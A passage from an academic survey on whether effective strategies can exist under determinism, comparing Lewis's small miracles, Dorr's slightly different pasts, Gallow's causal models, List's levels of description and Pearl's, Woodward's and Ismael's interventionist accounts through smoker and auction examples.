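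Adding more events to the description does not help as long as there are only two possible histories. If the smoker's lungs clear in one history but not the other, their state correlates perfectly with k, S and G, and the gene may be what clears them.

We could try to repair SC by leaving out of K any cause of G that works only through S. In the lung story, k works only through stopping, so we drop it, and SC gives the right answer, since 1 is greater than 0.5. In the gene story, k also works by another route, so it stays in, the sum is undefined, and we can't use SC to show that stopping is useless. To know which story applies, we need the causal knowledge that we hoped to get from the laws.

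Another repair is to treat conditional probability as basic, as some philosophers do, instead of defining it as a ratio. P(G | S & k2) can then have a value even though S and k2 never occur together. If the lung story is true, the value should be 1, because even with k2 she would live long if she stopped. The left side of SC is then 1, the right side is 0.5, and stopping counts as effective. If the gene story is true, the value should be 0, both sides are 0.5, and stopping does not count as effective. SC gives the right answer in both cases once we have these values, but the values come from counterfactuals about an act that the past and the laws exclude.

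Real populations vary far more than the two-state world does. Among people with the same health and habits, some stop smoking and some do not, and if a coin toss decides which of them stop, the result is good evidence about what stopping does. This holds even if the laws determine every toss, because whatever makes a coin land heads is unlikely to affect anyone's lungs by another route. The two-state world therefore gives us no reason to distrust clinical trials. The probability is undefined only when K describes the past fully enough to settle the act. But to justify using a less complete K, we have to claim that the details it omits affect the goal only through the act, which is itself a causal claim.

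### A nearly omniscient adviser

Pruss argues in a blog post that determinism makes one of the utilities in a decision undefined. He imagines Fred, who knows everything except what you will choose and what lies causally downstream of your choice, and who cares only about your interests. Ideally, you would make the choice that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. Let K be everything Fred knows. If your options are A and B, Fred expects the value U(AK) from A and U(BK) from B, where each expectation is conditional on K and the act. You usually do not know these values, and Pruss thinks that practical reasoning tries to estimate the difference between them.

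If determinism is true, K includes a past that entails your choice. Fred therefore already knows what you will do, and K is incompatible with one of the options. An expectation conditional on something impossible is undefined. In the two-state world, if Fred knows that k1 obtained, he can put a value on stopping but not on continuing. Pruss concludes that a person who is certain of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, because one of the two quantities she is trying to compare does not exist. He thinks that even someone who merely takes determinism seriously as a possibility has a problem. If we add that it must be possible to choose rationally without being wrong about the basic structure of reality, it follows that determinism is false.

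That last step draws a strong conclusion from a definition of conditional expectation that causal decision theorists need not accept. Lewis's formula takes its outcomes from dependency hypotheses, which need not describe the whole past. For example, the hypothesis "She would live long if she stopped and die early if she went on" is compatible with either act. Pruss himself sets aside possible exceptions that involve miracles. But his argument does show that causal decision theorists cannot get the outcomes they need by conditioning on the complete past, so they need some other account of what makes the counterfactuals true.

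### Where the replies disagree

The best-known reply to the one-act argument is Lewis's. He rejects O2 and lets the actual laws fail slightly, so that the smoker can act differently after an almost identical past. He uses the same idea against the consequence argument. Other philosophers also reject O2, but they keep the laws and drop the requirement that her whole past stay the same. On their view, a counterfactual about one part of the world holds only certain specified surroundings fixed. Jenann Ismael uses such local counterfactuals to answer Russell. This means rejecting the step from W3 to W4, because the act can be distinguished from the rest of the cross-section if we hold the surroundings fixed.

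Agency theorists explain causation through an agent's use of one event as a means to another. They can reject W1 because they do not think the laws alone are enough to identify effective strategies. They can also reject O2, on the ground that a deliberating agent treats her act as open and does not infer its consequences from the past that produced it. Eagle instead thinks Russell was wrong to assume that a cause must determine its effect, and that partial dependence is enough. This view also counts against W1, since an act could then promote a goal without the laws guaranteeing the result.

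Evidential decision theorists can accept every step of the one-act argument and still give the smoker advice. They need only the probability of a long life given that she stops, which is 1 in the two-state world whichever causal story is true. Their advice therefore has the same drawback as in Fisher's smoking gene problem. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes a compromise. The agent considers what would happen if she took an option and everything her decision does not affect stayed as it is, but she assumes that the option is compatible with those unaffected facts. This avoids Pruss's undefined utility, because she no longer has to combine an act with a past that excludes it. In the two-state world, however, she would assume k1 when evaluating stopping and k2 when evaluating continuing to smoke, so the proposal seems to favour stopping in the gene story as well.

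## What would have happened had the agent chosen differently

How long the smoker would have lived if she had gone on smoking depends on what else would have been different. Philosophers disagree about this, and a simpler act makes their answers easier to compare. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, imagines a bidder at a house auction whose rival has just bid slightly more than she had meant to pay. The bidder really wants the house and the hammer is about to fall, but she decides not to raise her hand. Suppose the rival had reached his own limit, so that one more bid would have won. Suppose also that the auctioneer gives gold catalogues to his richest customers, who win most auctions. Raising her hand would then have been an effective way to get the house, but picking up a gold catalogue from an empty chair would not.

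Four statements about the bidder are plausible, at least if determinism is true:

- Past: If she had raised her hand, the distant past would have been exactly the same.
- Laws: If she had raised her hand, the actual laws of nature would still have held without exception.
- Determinism: The distant past and the laws together entail everything that happens.
- Fact: She did not raise her hand.

Determinism and Fact imply that the distant past and the laws entail that her hand stayed down. According to Past and Laws, that past and those laws would have been the same if she had raised it. So if she had raised her hand, it would have stayed down, which is absurd.

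Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out a version of this puzzle about blinking. The reasoning relies on a principle he calls Closure, that if two things would each have been true, anything they jointly entail would also have been true. He also considers accepting the absurd result. Someone who thinks that we all tacitly take determinism to be false might say that in a deterministic world no counterfactual about a different choice makes sense. But given a description of a simple deterministic world that contains only dominoes and a bell, we can easily work out whether the bell would ring if a certain domino fell.

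Counterfactuals have more than one reading, which can make the puzzle look easier than it is. A woman at a tenth-floor window may say that if she jumped, she would die. She may also say that if she jumped, it would only be because someone had put up a safety net. Both remarks can be true, but the second is a backtracking counterfactual, so we can't use it to work out what jumping would cause. The puzzle concerns the reading used in the first remark.

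### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis rejects Laws. He points out that when we suppose that something about the present were different, we feel free to reason from whatever we know about the past, but not from everything we know about the future. On his theory, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. He ranks the kinds of similarity in this order:

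1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws.
2. Make the region that exactly matches the actual world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to merely approximate similarity.

A violation in this sense, or "miracle", is an event in another world that breaks our laws but not the laws of that world. We can apply the ranking to four worlds in which the bidder raises her hand.

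| World | Violations of our laws | Exact match with actual history |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire just before she decides, and she bids | One small | Everything up to the firing |
| Our laws hold throughout, and she bids | None | None |
| Her hand jumps from her lap into the air in an instant | Large | Everything up to the jump |
| The neurons fire, she bids, and further miracles then remove every trace of the bid | Large | Nearly everything |

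The last two worlds violate our laws on a large scale, so neither is the closest to ours. Removing every trace of a bid, for example, would mean correcting the light reflected from her hand and the memories of everyone in the room. Of the other two, the world with the extra neurons is closer, because an exact match with our world counts for more than avoiding a small violation of its laws. In that world the laws hold once the neurons have fired, so the auctioneer sees her hand and she gets the house.

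Lewis allows a short period of backtracking before the act, so the past does not always stay the same right up to it. Beebee asks what would have happened if she had arrived at the pub in ten minutes' time, when in fact she stays at her desk. The pub is a five-minute walk away. It would take a large miracle for her to appear in its doorway at the last moment, so Lewis would choose a world in which she gets a sudden desire for beer five minutes earlier and walks there.

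In the auction, his theory separates the effective strategy from the ineffective one. If a small miracle in the bidder's brain had made her pick up a gold catalogue, her bank balance would have been the same, and she would still have lost the house. The ranking gives this result without relying on the notion of a cause.

Lewis's theory does not work as well in every case. Elga (2001) describes Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00 and has a cooked egg by 8:05. On Lewis's theory, if she had not cracked it, there would have been no cooked egg, provided that the closest world in which she does not crack it matches ours before 8:00 and differs afterwards. Elga argues that another world is just as close. If we ran the laws backwards from the actual state of the kitchen at 8:05, the egg would uncook itself and go back into its shell. This reversal requires such exact coordination among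 the molecules that a tiny change at 8:05 would prevent it. So there is a world that needs only one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards, but has a very different past, in which Gretta never cracks the egg and the cooked egg is still in the pan at 8:05.

Lewis's ranking gives us no reason to prefer a world that matches our past to one that matches our future. If we count Elga's world as close, cracking an egg is no longer an effective way to get it cooked. We could avoid this by stipulating that the past stays the same, and many people who appeal to small miracles do. But Lewis had hoped to explain why we can affect the future and not the past, and the stipulation leaves this unexplained.

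### Can the bidder break a law?

Lewis returned to small miracles in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), his reply to the consequence argument. One premise of that argument is that nobody can make the laws of nature false, which Lewis thinks could mean either of two things. The first is that the bidder cannot do anything that would itself break a law or cause something else to break one. Lewis agrees with that, since she cannot throw a stone faster than light. The second is that she cannot do anything such that, if she did it, some law would have been broken. Lewis denies this because she was able to raise her hand, and if she had, a law would already have been broken inside her head, though the breach would not have been her act or an effect of it.

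Beebee calls an ability strong if exercising it would itself break a law or cause a law to be broken, and weak if exercising it would merely require that a law be broken. She objects that nothing in Lewis's theory of counterfactuals ensures that the miracle would come before everything the bidder does, including deciding to raise her hand. In the closest world in which the bidder decides to bid, the decision itself may be the first departure from actual history. If so, and if she was able to make that decision, she had a strong ability.

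Lewis cannot reply that any event missing from actual history needs an earlier miracle to produce it, because that miracle is also missing from actual history and would need an earlier one, and so on forever. He could say that the departure from actual history can begin in many equally close ways, and that only some of them begin with the decision. But he admits that in some possible worlds a single way of departing takes the smallest miracle, and Beebee thinks ours might be one of them. Nor can he say that worlds in which people perform miraculous acts are too remote to matter, because the world in which the decision is a miracle may be the very world in which the bidder raises her hand.

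Part of the trouble is Lewis's definition of a law-breaking event as one that cannot occur in any world where our laws hold. A stone flying faster than light meets this definition, but someone appearing from nowhere in a pub doorway does not, because people can arrive there without breaking any law of nature. Beebee therefore counts an event as law-breaking if it is incompatible with the laws given the circumstances in which it happens. On this definition, ordinary acts such as deciding to bid can break laws.

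Beebee traces the problem to Lewis's attitude to laws. If laws are just patterns in what happens, as Humeans think, a small exception is nothing special, and there is no reason to rule it out when it is someone's decision. If laws instead constrain events, it is hard to see how the bidder could have done something that required a law to be broken anywhere. Neither view supports granting people the weak ability while denying them the strong one. She concludes that compatibilists should either accept that people can perform law-breaking acts or stop claiming that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise.

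A defender of Lewis can question how much he needed to prove. According to *The Explanatory Power of Local Miracle Compatibilism*, Lewis took it for granted that we can raise our arms and cannot jump over buildings, and asked what follows if determinism is true. He was not trying to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being able to act. To resist the consequence argument, he needs to show only that being able to raise a hand does not imply a power to break laws. Beebee's later paper, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, agrees that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require the ability to perform miracles. But she still thinks that Lewis cannot rule out such an ability without a broadly conditional account of abilities.

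Lewis's papers include an outline of another account, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss. On this account, a person is able to do something if and only if nothing robustly prevents her from doing it. This may provide the best reply to Beebee. Many small differences in the bidder's brain would have led her to bid, so nothing robustly prevented her from bidding, whereas no small difference would have let her move her hand faster than light. A defender of Lewis could then admit that the bidder's decision might have been the miracle but deny that this gives her any remarkable power. This reply concedes Beebee's point about strong abilities but keeps the distinction between what people can and cannot do that made Lewis's view attractive.

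In *Breakin' the Law*, Nelson holds that an ability to break laws would adequately answer the consequence argument, but not the more serious worry that determinism takes away our control over what we do. This dispute doesn't affect the bidder's strategy, because whether the miracle is her decision or some earlier event in her brain, her hand goes up, the auctioneer sees it and she gets the house.

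### Dorr's slightly different past

One of Dorr's objections to small miracles concerns strategies. He imagines Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law that is in fact true. Nancy, his opponent in a public debate, wrongly believes that the law has isolated exceptions. Nobody gives Frank a glass of water. If someone had, then on Lewis's view there would have been a small miracle, Nancy would have been right, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

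By this reasoning, withholding the water was a way of saving Frank's life's work, and so was everything else that anyone actually did. Frank would never need to regret anything, because however foolishly he had behaved, he could tell himself that had he acted otherwise, his whole career would have been a mistake. If he usually buys ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house, his confidence that he will do it again gives him a reason to. Lewis's theory therefore seems to make some acts effective that obviously are not, if the agent cares enough about the laws.

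Dorr keeps Laws and rejects Past. If the bidder had raised her hand, history would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the bid. Everything people normally rely on when they reason about the past, such as her savings and the rival's limit, would have been the same.

Lewis had considered this idea and doubted that there were suitable worlds. In a world like ours, small differences soon grow into large ones, so he thought that two deterministic worlds could hardly stay nearly alike for very long. Dorr replies that we can always choose a smaller difference to start with. Let Φ(x, p) be the state that the laws produce x units of time after state p, and let d measure how different two states are. In our best deterministic theories Φ is continuous, and it is plausible that d is too. So if p is the actual initial state, then for any length of time t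 and any margin ε, however small, every initial state p′ close enough to p satisfies

d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to t.

If the past is finite, we can find lawful worlds that stay as close to ours as we like for as long as we like.

One of these worlds must also contain a raised hand at the right moment, and the growth of small differences helps Dorr here. If differences grow tenfold every second, a difference just large enough to raise the bidder's hand was only a billionth as large nine seconds earlier. The faster differences grow, the more varied are the futures of worlds with almost identical pasts. Scientists successfully model the firing of neurons as partly random, and the outcome in such systems usually depends on minute details of the starting state. Dorr therefore expects that almost any pattern of firing a human brain is capable of could follow an almost identical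 past.

He supports this with a conjecture from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the large-scale behaviour of matter by the motion of its particles. Roughly, once we know the world's present large-scale state, knowing its large-scale past doesn't help us predict its large-scale future. Nobody has proved this, but physicists rely on it to derive extremely accurate equations. If it is true, there are lawful worlds with almost exactly our past in which a bidder raises her hand, and even some in which puffs of air are about to type out *Hamlet* on Dorr's keyboard.

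Some suppositions are harder to reconcile with an almost identical past. Suppose that everyone in line to be president of the United States was in Washington yesterday. If a large comet had hit the city, the country would have had no president. But a comet could have reached Washington only by taking a different course for weeks or years beforehand, and astronomers would have seen it coming. Dorr suggests that we could keep Earth's history roughly the same by supposing that unlikely arrangements of air molecules hid the comet from their telescopes. He also thinks it would be tolerable to say that our judgment about the president is mistaken.

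People may also worry that if the remote past would have been different had the bidder chosen differently, the bidder must be able to cause changes in it. Dorr answers that everyone has to allow some backtracking. If he had been driving to Princeton at noon yesterday, he would have left his kitchen shortly before noon, but the driving would not have caused him to leave. So one event can depend counterfactually on another without being caused by it.

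This answer creates a problem for effective strategies, because if dependence is not enough for causation, it is not enough to make a strategy effective either. Someone who wanted a particle to have been in a slightly different place a billion years ago might get her wish if she raised her hand, yet nobody would call this a way of moving the particle. Dorr's example is Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there will be no glass of water on her lectern during a certain debate. On his view, if we had put one there, her career would have been devoted to a mistake. He finds this much easier to accept than the result about Frank, because laws can be simple enough for people to care about, while a physical description of a past that settles where a glass will be is far too complicated for anyone to grasp. His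 theory is mostly right about how to achieve goals that people actually have.

It gives that advice only because our world allows so many lawful histories. In the previous section's world with two possible pasts, the smoker has the gene for a long life in the only lawful history in which she stops. If she actually lacks the gene, Dorr would have to say that she would have had it if she had stopped, so stopping would look effective even in the gene story. Lewis could suppose that a small miracle made her stop without changing her genes.

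Dorr thinks that anyone who rejects Past in the puzzle should probably also reject the claim that the past would have been the same if the bidder had done anything else she was able to do. One version of the argument that determinism rules out free will depends on that claim. This does not favour Dorr's theory over Lewis's, because Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) have developed some accounts of the ability to do otherwise that use different pasts and others that use local miracles.

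### Gallow's separate models

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, thinks that both Past and Laws are true when we read them as being about what the bidder can influence. He gives up Closure instead. His theory uses causal models, which consist of variables and equations. Let H be 1 if the bidder raises her hand and 0 if she does not. Let R be 1 if the rival can afford to go higher, and let W be 1 if she gets the house. The model has one equation:

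W := H × (1 − R)

The sign := shows that H and R influence W, and not the reverse. H and R are exogenous variables, which can vary freely, and W is endogenous, since the equation determines its value. In fact H = 0 and R = 0, so W = 0. To find out what would have happened if she had bid, we set H to 1, leave R at 0, and calculate that W = 1. (If H had its own equation, we would first delete that equation.) If we added a variable for the gold catalogue, it would not appear in the equation for W, so changing it would make no difference to W.

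According to Gallow, a counterfactual is true if some correct model yields it. We can build a model with H and a variable M for whether anything violates the laws. Neither variable influences the other, so when we set H to 1, M stays at 0, and Laws is true. We can also build a model with H and a variable C for whether the initial conditions of the universe were the actual ones. When we set H to 1, C stays at 1, and Past is true.

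But no correct model contains H, M and C together. Gallow requires that every combination of values in a model be possible, and it is not possible for the bidder to raise her hand if the initial conditions are the actual ones and nothing violates the laws. He has an independent reason for this requirement. Suppose a die has landed on five. If we treated "it landed high" and "it landed odd" as separate variables, we might have to accept that if the die had not landed high, it would still have landed odd. This seems false, because it might have landed on two.

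Gallow still has to show that the bidder's hand has no influence on the laws. H influences M only if M varies with H and some rule gives the value of M from the value of H in every world not too different from ours. He counts among these worlds some where her hand stays down but other details differ. If these worlds differ from ours because of small miracles, something violates the laws in some of the worlds where her hand stays down, but nothing does in ours, so H does not settle M. If they differ because of their pasts, nothing violates the laws whether her hand goes up or not, so M does not vary with H. Either way, H does not influence M, and a similar argument shows that her hand has no influence on the initial conditions.

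This argument depends on considering other worlds in which her hand stays down, as well as the actual one. Gallow defends this with an example from history. The Defenestration of Prague in 1618 grew out of a religious conflict, and would not have happened if Jesus had not been born. But his birth did not guarantee it, since small differences in how he was born could have led to a very different history. To see this, we have to consider other ways he might have been born, as well as the actual one.

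A drawback of Gallow's theory is that it doesn't settle whether, if the bidder had raised her hand, either the past would have been different or something would have violated the laws. It gives no answer because no correct model contains everything in the question. Gallow compares this with a coin that you could flip but don't. Nothing you could do would make it land heads, and nothing would make it land tails. Yet you can affect whether it lands either heads or tails by flipping it. So you may have no control over two facts separately but still have control over their combination.

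The coin is a good counterexample to the principle about control, but it does not show that Closure fails. "If you flipped it, it would not land heads" is not true, and neither is the matching claim about tails, so there are no two true counterfactuals to combine. Gallow, by contrast, accepts both Past and Laws but refuses to combine them because of the requirement on models. He can add that ordinary reasoning is mostly unaffected, because a correct model that yields two consequences of an act also yields their conjunction.

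Of these theories, Gallow's gives the most direct account of effective strategies. On his theory, the bidder should hold fixed whatever her hand does not influence, and Frank's career does not depend on a glass of water. Gallow also tries to say when one thing influences another without assuming any causal facts. But he relies on a set of worlds that are not too different from ours, and if our universe is deterministic, every other world in the set has either a miracle or a different past. He thinks it doesn't matter for his purposes which we choose. His theory also doesn't require the bidder to be free. He argues that even if determined agents are never free to do otherwise, we still need counterfactuals to explain why things happen as they do.

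### Several futures at the level of people

The philosopher Christian List avoids the conflict between Past and Laws in another way. He argues that we describe agents at a higher level than particles, and that events at this level may be undetermined even if physics is deterministic. Suppose that there are just two exact physical states the auction room could be in before the bid:

| Exact physical state | Description of the bidder before | What the physical laws lead to |
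|---|---|---|
| a | Undecided | Hand up |
| b | Undecided | Hand down |

Each physical state has only one possible future, but "undecided" covers both states and so has two. If we talk only about people, the bidder could have raised her hand after exactly the same past without breaking the laws that apply at that level. Dorr would describe the same alternative as one in which the past was microscopically different. List replies that the microscopic differences do not belong in a description of her as an agent.

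A critic may say that this only reflects our ignorance. If the room was in state b, her hand was going to stay down, whether or not a psychologist could have known it. List thinks the openness is objective, because someone who knew every psychological fact about the bidder would still find two possible futures, and List sees no reason to treat the physical description as the only one that counts. But the choice of level cannot be arbitrary. If we described a prisoner in chains only as a person in a room, it would seem possible for him to walk out. So List needs to use the level that best explains what people do, and a good explanation of the prisoner's behaviour has to mention the chains.

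If this works, it gives the bidder an ability to do otherwise. It also helps with the undefined probabilities of the previous section. Raising her hand is compatible with being undecided, so we can ask how likely she is to get the house if she raises her hand, given that she is undecided.

Even if several futures are open to the smoker, it does not follow that we can tell which of her acts would be effective. If we describe her in the two-state world simply as undecided, both acts are open to her, but we have left out whether she has the gene, so we again cannot tell the lung story from the gene story. If we add the gene to the description, only one act is open to her. In a more varied world, we could hold the gene fixed and still find both acts open, but the openness of several futures is not a reason to hold it fixed.

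## Counterfactuals about parts of the world

To find out whether stopping would lengthen her life, the smoker has to vary her act while holding her genes fixed. The interventionist account of causation, whose main versions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, gives a reason for holding them fixed. On this account, one thing causes another if we could change the second by setting the first in a way that cuts its links to its usual causes. If we set the smoker's act in this way, her genes stay the same because her act does not influence them. Gallow's model of the auction uses the same principle.

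### Replacing an equation

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, explains the method with a circuit that has two components. One doubles its input X to produce Y, and the other adds 1 to Y to produce Z:

Y := 2X

Z := Y + 1

X is exogenous, and Y and Z are endogenous. If X is 3, then Y is 6 and Z is 7. To find out what would happen if we set Y to 0, we replace the equation for Y with Y := 0 and leave the other equation unchanged. Z is now 1. X is still 3, because the circuit has no component through which Y could affect X.

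Algebra lets us rewrite the two equations as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1 without changing their solutions. But if each equation describes a component, the new equations describe a different circuit, with Z as its input. Setting Y to 0 in that circuit makes X 0 and leaves Z unchanged. The two circuits behave alike until somebody interferes with them. Pearl therefore takes each equation in a causal model to stand for a separate mechanism, which we could alter without altering the others. He counts Y as a cause of Z if, after we remove the equation for Y, the solution for Z depends on the value we give Y.

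Setting a variable is different from observing it. Seeing a low barometer reading makes a storm more probable, but pushing the needle down does not. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x, so P(storm | low reading) is greater than P(storm), while P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm). Experimenters physically carry out the same operation in a randomized trial, where a coin toss replaces whatever would have led each patient to take or refuse the drug.

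Woodward describes more exactly what such an operation has to be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- I alone determines the value of X.
- I does not affect Y except through X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X is a cause of I.
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

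Let X be taking a drug and Y be recovery. If patients recover because a doctor's attention cheers them up, the doctor's procedure violates the second condition. If he gives the drug to the patients who already look healthiest, his procedure violates the third.

All four conditions mention causes, so we cannot use them to define causation in non-causal terms. We can still use them to learn whether the drug works, because they require us to know something about the causes and effects of the doctor's procedure, but not whether the drug works. However, the interventionist account does not help anyone who hopes to derive effective strategies from laws that contain no causal information.

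The two versions also differ over whether an intervention has to be possible. In Pearl's version, we replace an equation without asking whether anything could bring the change about. In Woodward's version, the intervention must be possible in some sense, but it need not be physically possible. We only need a coherent, empirically grounded theory to work out what would follow. This matters under determinism because, if an intervention had to be compatible with the laws and the complete actual past, nothing could count as an intervention that made the smoker do anything other than what she actually does.

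### Two models of the two-state world

In the world with two possible pasts, k1 leads to both stopping and a long life, and k2 leads to neither. Let k be 1 if the past state was k1 and 0 if it was k2. Let S be 1 if the smoker stops, and G be 1 if she lives long. In the lung story, stopping lengthens her life:

S := k

G := S

In the gene story, the past produces both her stopping and her long life:

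S := k

G := k

If nobody interferes, S and G are both 1 after k1 and both 0 after k2, whichever model is right. Setting S gives different results:

| | After k1, set S to 0 | After k2, set S to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lung model | G = 0 | G = 1 |
| Gene model | G = 1 | G = 0 |

With k1 and k2 equally likely, P(G | do(S = 1)) is 1 and P(G | do(S = 0)) is 0 in the lung model, while both are 0.5 in the gene model. All four probabilities are defined because we replace the equation that would have excluded stopping after k2, so we never have to divide by its probability.

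The equations also show why the laws of this world do not determine which story is true. Substituting the first equation of the lung model into the second gives the gene model, so the two models have exactly the same solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar pair of models to show that two systems can imply the same correlations in everything observed so far but different results from an intervention.

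Pearl describes a real dispute of this kind. After the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, the tobacco industry and some prominent statisticians replied that a smoking gene might be the cause instead. Any data about smoking and cancer alone would fit either theory. According to Pearl, if smoking causes cancer through tar in the lungs, researchers could calculate the size of the effect by measuring the tar as well. This works in a population where some smokers have less tar than others, but not in the two-state world, where the condition of the smoker's lungs never varies independently of her smoking.

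### Ismael's reply

Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, uses the interventionist account to answer people who worry that the state of the early universe already settled what they would do. Her reply has five steps:

- I1. From the global laws, we can work out how the whole of history would vary if its initial state were different.
- I2. Once the initial state is given, the global laws carry no information about what would happen if some local part of the world varied freely later on.
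- I3. We get this information from models of the parts.
- I4. When we embed the model of a part in a wider model, we restrict the values its inputs can take, but we do not contradict what the narrower model implies about other values.
- I5. So a wider model in which the past determines an act does not overrule a narrower one in which the act varies.

The argument for I2 is clearest in a later paper, *Causal Content and Global Laws*, where Ismael (2018) imagines a law on which one quantity, A, is always a fixed multiple of another, B, and a later quantity, C, depends on them. Suppose A is always twice B, and C is always three times B. If B is now 2, then A is 4 and C will be 6. A may cause C, B may cause C, or some earlier event, D, may cause all three.

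| | Set A to 10, keep B at 2 | Set B to 10, keep A at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A causes C | C = 15 | C = 6 |
| B causes C | C = 6 | C = 30 |
| D causes A, B and C | C = 6 | C = 6 |

No lawful history contains either of the combinations at the top of the table, so someone who knew every lawful history would still not know which row was right. Ismael calls a supposition that conflicts with the laws a counterlegal, and she thinks we need counterlegals to describe local causal structure.

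Her newsreader example shows why this matters to someone who wants to change what happens. On a newscast, a weatherman forecasts rain, and then President Obama announces new measures in Afghanistan. Suppose both men are always right. Firing Obama would prevent the measures, but firing the weatherman would not prevent the rain. Comparing what the two men said with what happened afterwards would not reveal this difference.

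For I3 and I4, Ismael uses the example of a car engine. If an engine were sealed off from the rest of the universe, a single rule might let us calculate its state at one time from its state at any other. That rule would be enough for someone who only wanted to predict the engine. But Joe, who wants to be a mechanic, has to learn how the parts work. The camshaft turns circular motion into a downward push on the valves, and the strength of the push depends on how fast the camshaft turns. Each valve has a spring that closes it when the push stops. As the piston moves down, the intake valve lets fuel and air into the cylinder, and when the piston reaches the bottom, the valve closes and traps them there. Joe learns all this before he studies how the parts constrain one another in the assembled engine.

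Joe can now work out what would happen if he pressed on a valve while the camshaft was still, although this never happens when the engine is running normally. In the running engine, the camshaft determines when each valve opens, so some of the cases covered by the rule for a loose valve do not arise, but the rule is still true. Joe could not have worked out this rule from the rule for the whole engine, because different parts, put together differently, could have produced the same overall motion.

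The smoker's decision also appears in several models. It is endogenous in a model that goes back to her childhood, or to the beginning of the universe, but exogenous in the model she uses to decide what to do. Ismael thinks these models are compatible, just as a view of a building from close up is compatible with a view from far away.

This reply rejects premise O2 of the one-act argument. According to O2, there is a fact about how long the smoker would live if she kept smoking only if some lawful history with her actual past has her keep smoking. Ismael can agree that there is no such history. On her view, it follows only that we cannot get the fact from the global laws, and we may still get it from what we know about lungs and smoke. Her answer to the whole-state argument depends on what counts as a law. If only global laws count, she can accept W4 (the laws do not distinguish the smoker's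 act from the rest of the cross-section) and reject W1 (an effective act must be one that the laws distinguish). If rules for parts of the world also count, she can keep W1 and deny that W4 follows from W3.

The comparison with the engine is imperfect because Joe can remove a valve from outside the engine, whereas the smoker is part of the universe and cannot act on it from outside. Pearl grants that causality disappears if we model the entire universe, because we can no longer distinguish what manipulates from what is manipulated. He answers, correctly, that scientists hardly ever do this, but a person who worries about determinism is thinking about the entire universe, even if she could never use it in a calculation. Ismael has to show that the narrower facts still hold when we consider the universe as a whole.

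### Parts before wholes

The five steps require only that rules for parts hold alongside the global laws. Ismael also makes the stronger claim that the rules for parts are more basic and the global laws derive from them. She opposes what she calls globalism, the view that the most basic laws relate complete states of the universe. She thinks most philosophers since Russell have assumed it without argument.

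One of her reasons is that our evidence comes from studying parts of the world. Scientists isolate a part in a laboratory, change one thing, and see what else changes. Combining what is known about several parts lets engineers predict the behaviour of a bridge unlike any that exists. Nobody can test claims about a whole universe this way, because we observe only one, so any support for them comes from what we know about the parts. It would therefore be strange to trust the global laws while doubting what we have learned about parts such as valves.

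Her other reason is about physics. Newton's theory contains rules for simple components and for combining them, and we can apply it to any number of particles in any arrangement. The formula in which Russell found no causes is the form these rules take for the particular collection of things in our universe. Ismael thinks he should have started with the basic rules instead of this formula. She compares them to the rules for how each chess piece may move, which do not force the game to go in one particular way.

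O2 and W1 both rest on the assumption that any fact about what would happen has to come from the global laws. The claim about priority bears on this assumption. If it were true, a defender of O2 could say that what we call the rules for lungs are only summaries of lawful histories, and that we can't use them to work out what would happen in a case that no lawful history contains.

Ismael also claims that the choice between models is practical. On this view, a person deciding what to do wants to compare outcomes, so she uses a model in which her act varies. A psychologist studying her treats the act as an effect, and neither model is uniquely correct. This removes the main reason for accepting O2, which was that we should hold all of the past fixed because nobody can affect it. Ismael denies that anything is absolutely fixed or absolutely variable. We can say what would vary with the smoker's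 act if we held certain things fixed. If we hold the complete past fixed, her act cannot vary, so we can no longer ask what difference it would make.

A philosopher could accept the practical claim without accepting the claim about priority. Dorr, for example, derives his counterfactuals from lawful histories of the whole universe and chooses histories that match ours in the ways people normally rely on.

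### Does the modeller decide what works?

If modellers choose what to hold fixed, they may seem to choose which strategies are effective too. Suppose an insurance salesman builds a model in which he varies whether people buy a TIAA policy and holds fixed the generalization that TIAA's customers have healthy habits. In his model, buying a policy makes people exercise more and therefore live longer. What is wrong with this model?

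Ismael has a good answer to the salesman. Modellers usually pick the range of circumstances that the model should cover and then test what stays constant across it, rather than picking their invariants one by one. If the salesman gave policies to people at random, he would find that they did not start to exercise, so his generalization is not an invariant and his model is wrong. In *Causation in a physical world*, a survey that shares its title with Field's paper, Ismael says that once we specify the variables and the context, it is a factual question whether one variable causes another.

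Two correct models can support opposite advice. In a model of the town where people who buy cigarettes at gyms end up exercising, smoking protects the heart as long as the shops stay where they are. In a model that also covers towns where grocers sell cigarettes, smoking does not protect it. The smoker needs to know which model to use, but she cannot work that out from the facts relative to each model.

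Ismael says that a person making a decision should hold fixed the conditions that she can expect to find when she acts and that her choice does not affect. Someone deciding whether to spend part of the autumn in Miami needs to know what the weather will be like then and whether her children will still be in school, rather than assume that everything will be as it is today. This makes effectiveness objective in the sense that matters to the smoker. Given her goal and the circumstances in which she will act, it is not up to her whether stopping smoking achieves that goal.

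Ismael admits that what to hold fixed is partly a causal question. Cartwright had the same trouble deciding which factors belong in K. To apply Ismael's rule, the smoker must already know that stopping affects her lungs but not her genes. So the rule is a way of using causal knowledge and doesn't explain where the causal facts come from. Ismael adds that the modeller's choices also determine which way influence runs. This claim brings her close to the agency theorists and is harder to reconcile with objectivity.

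### What makes the counterfactuals true?

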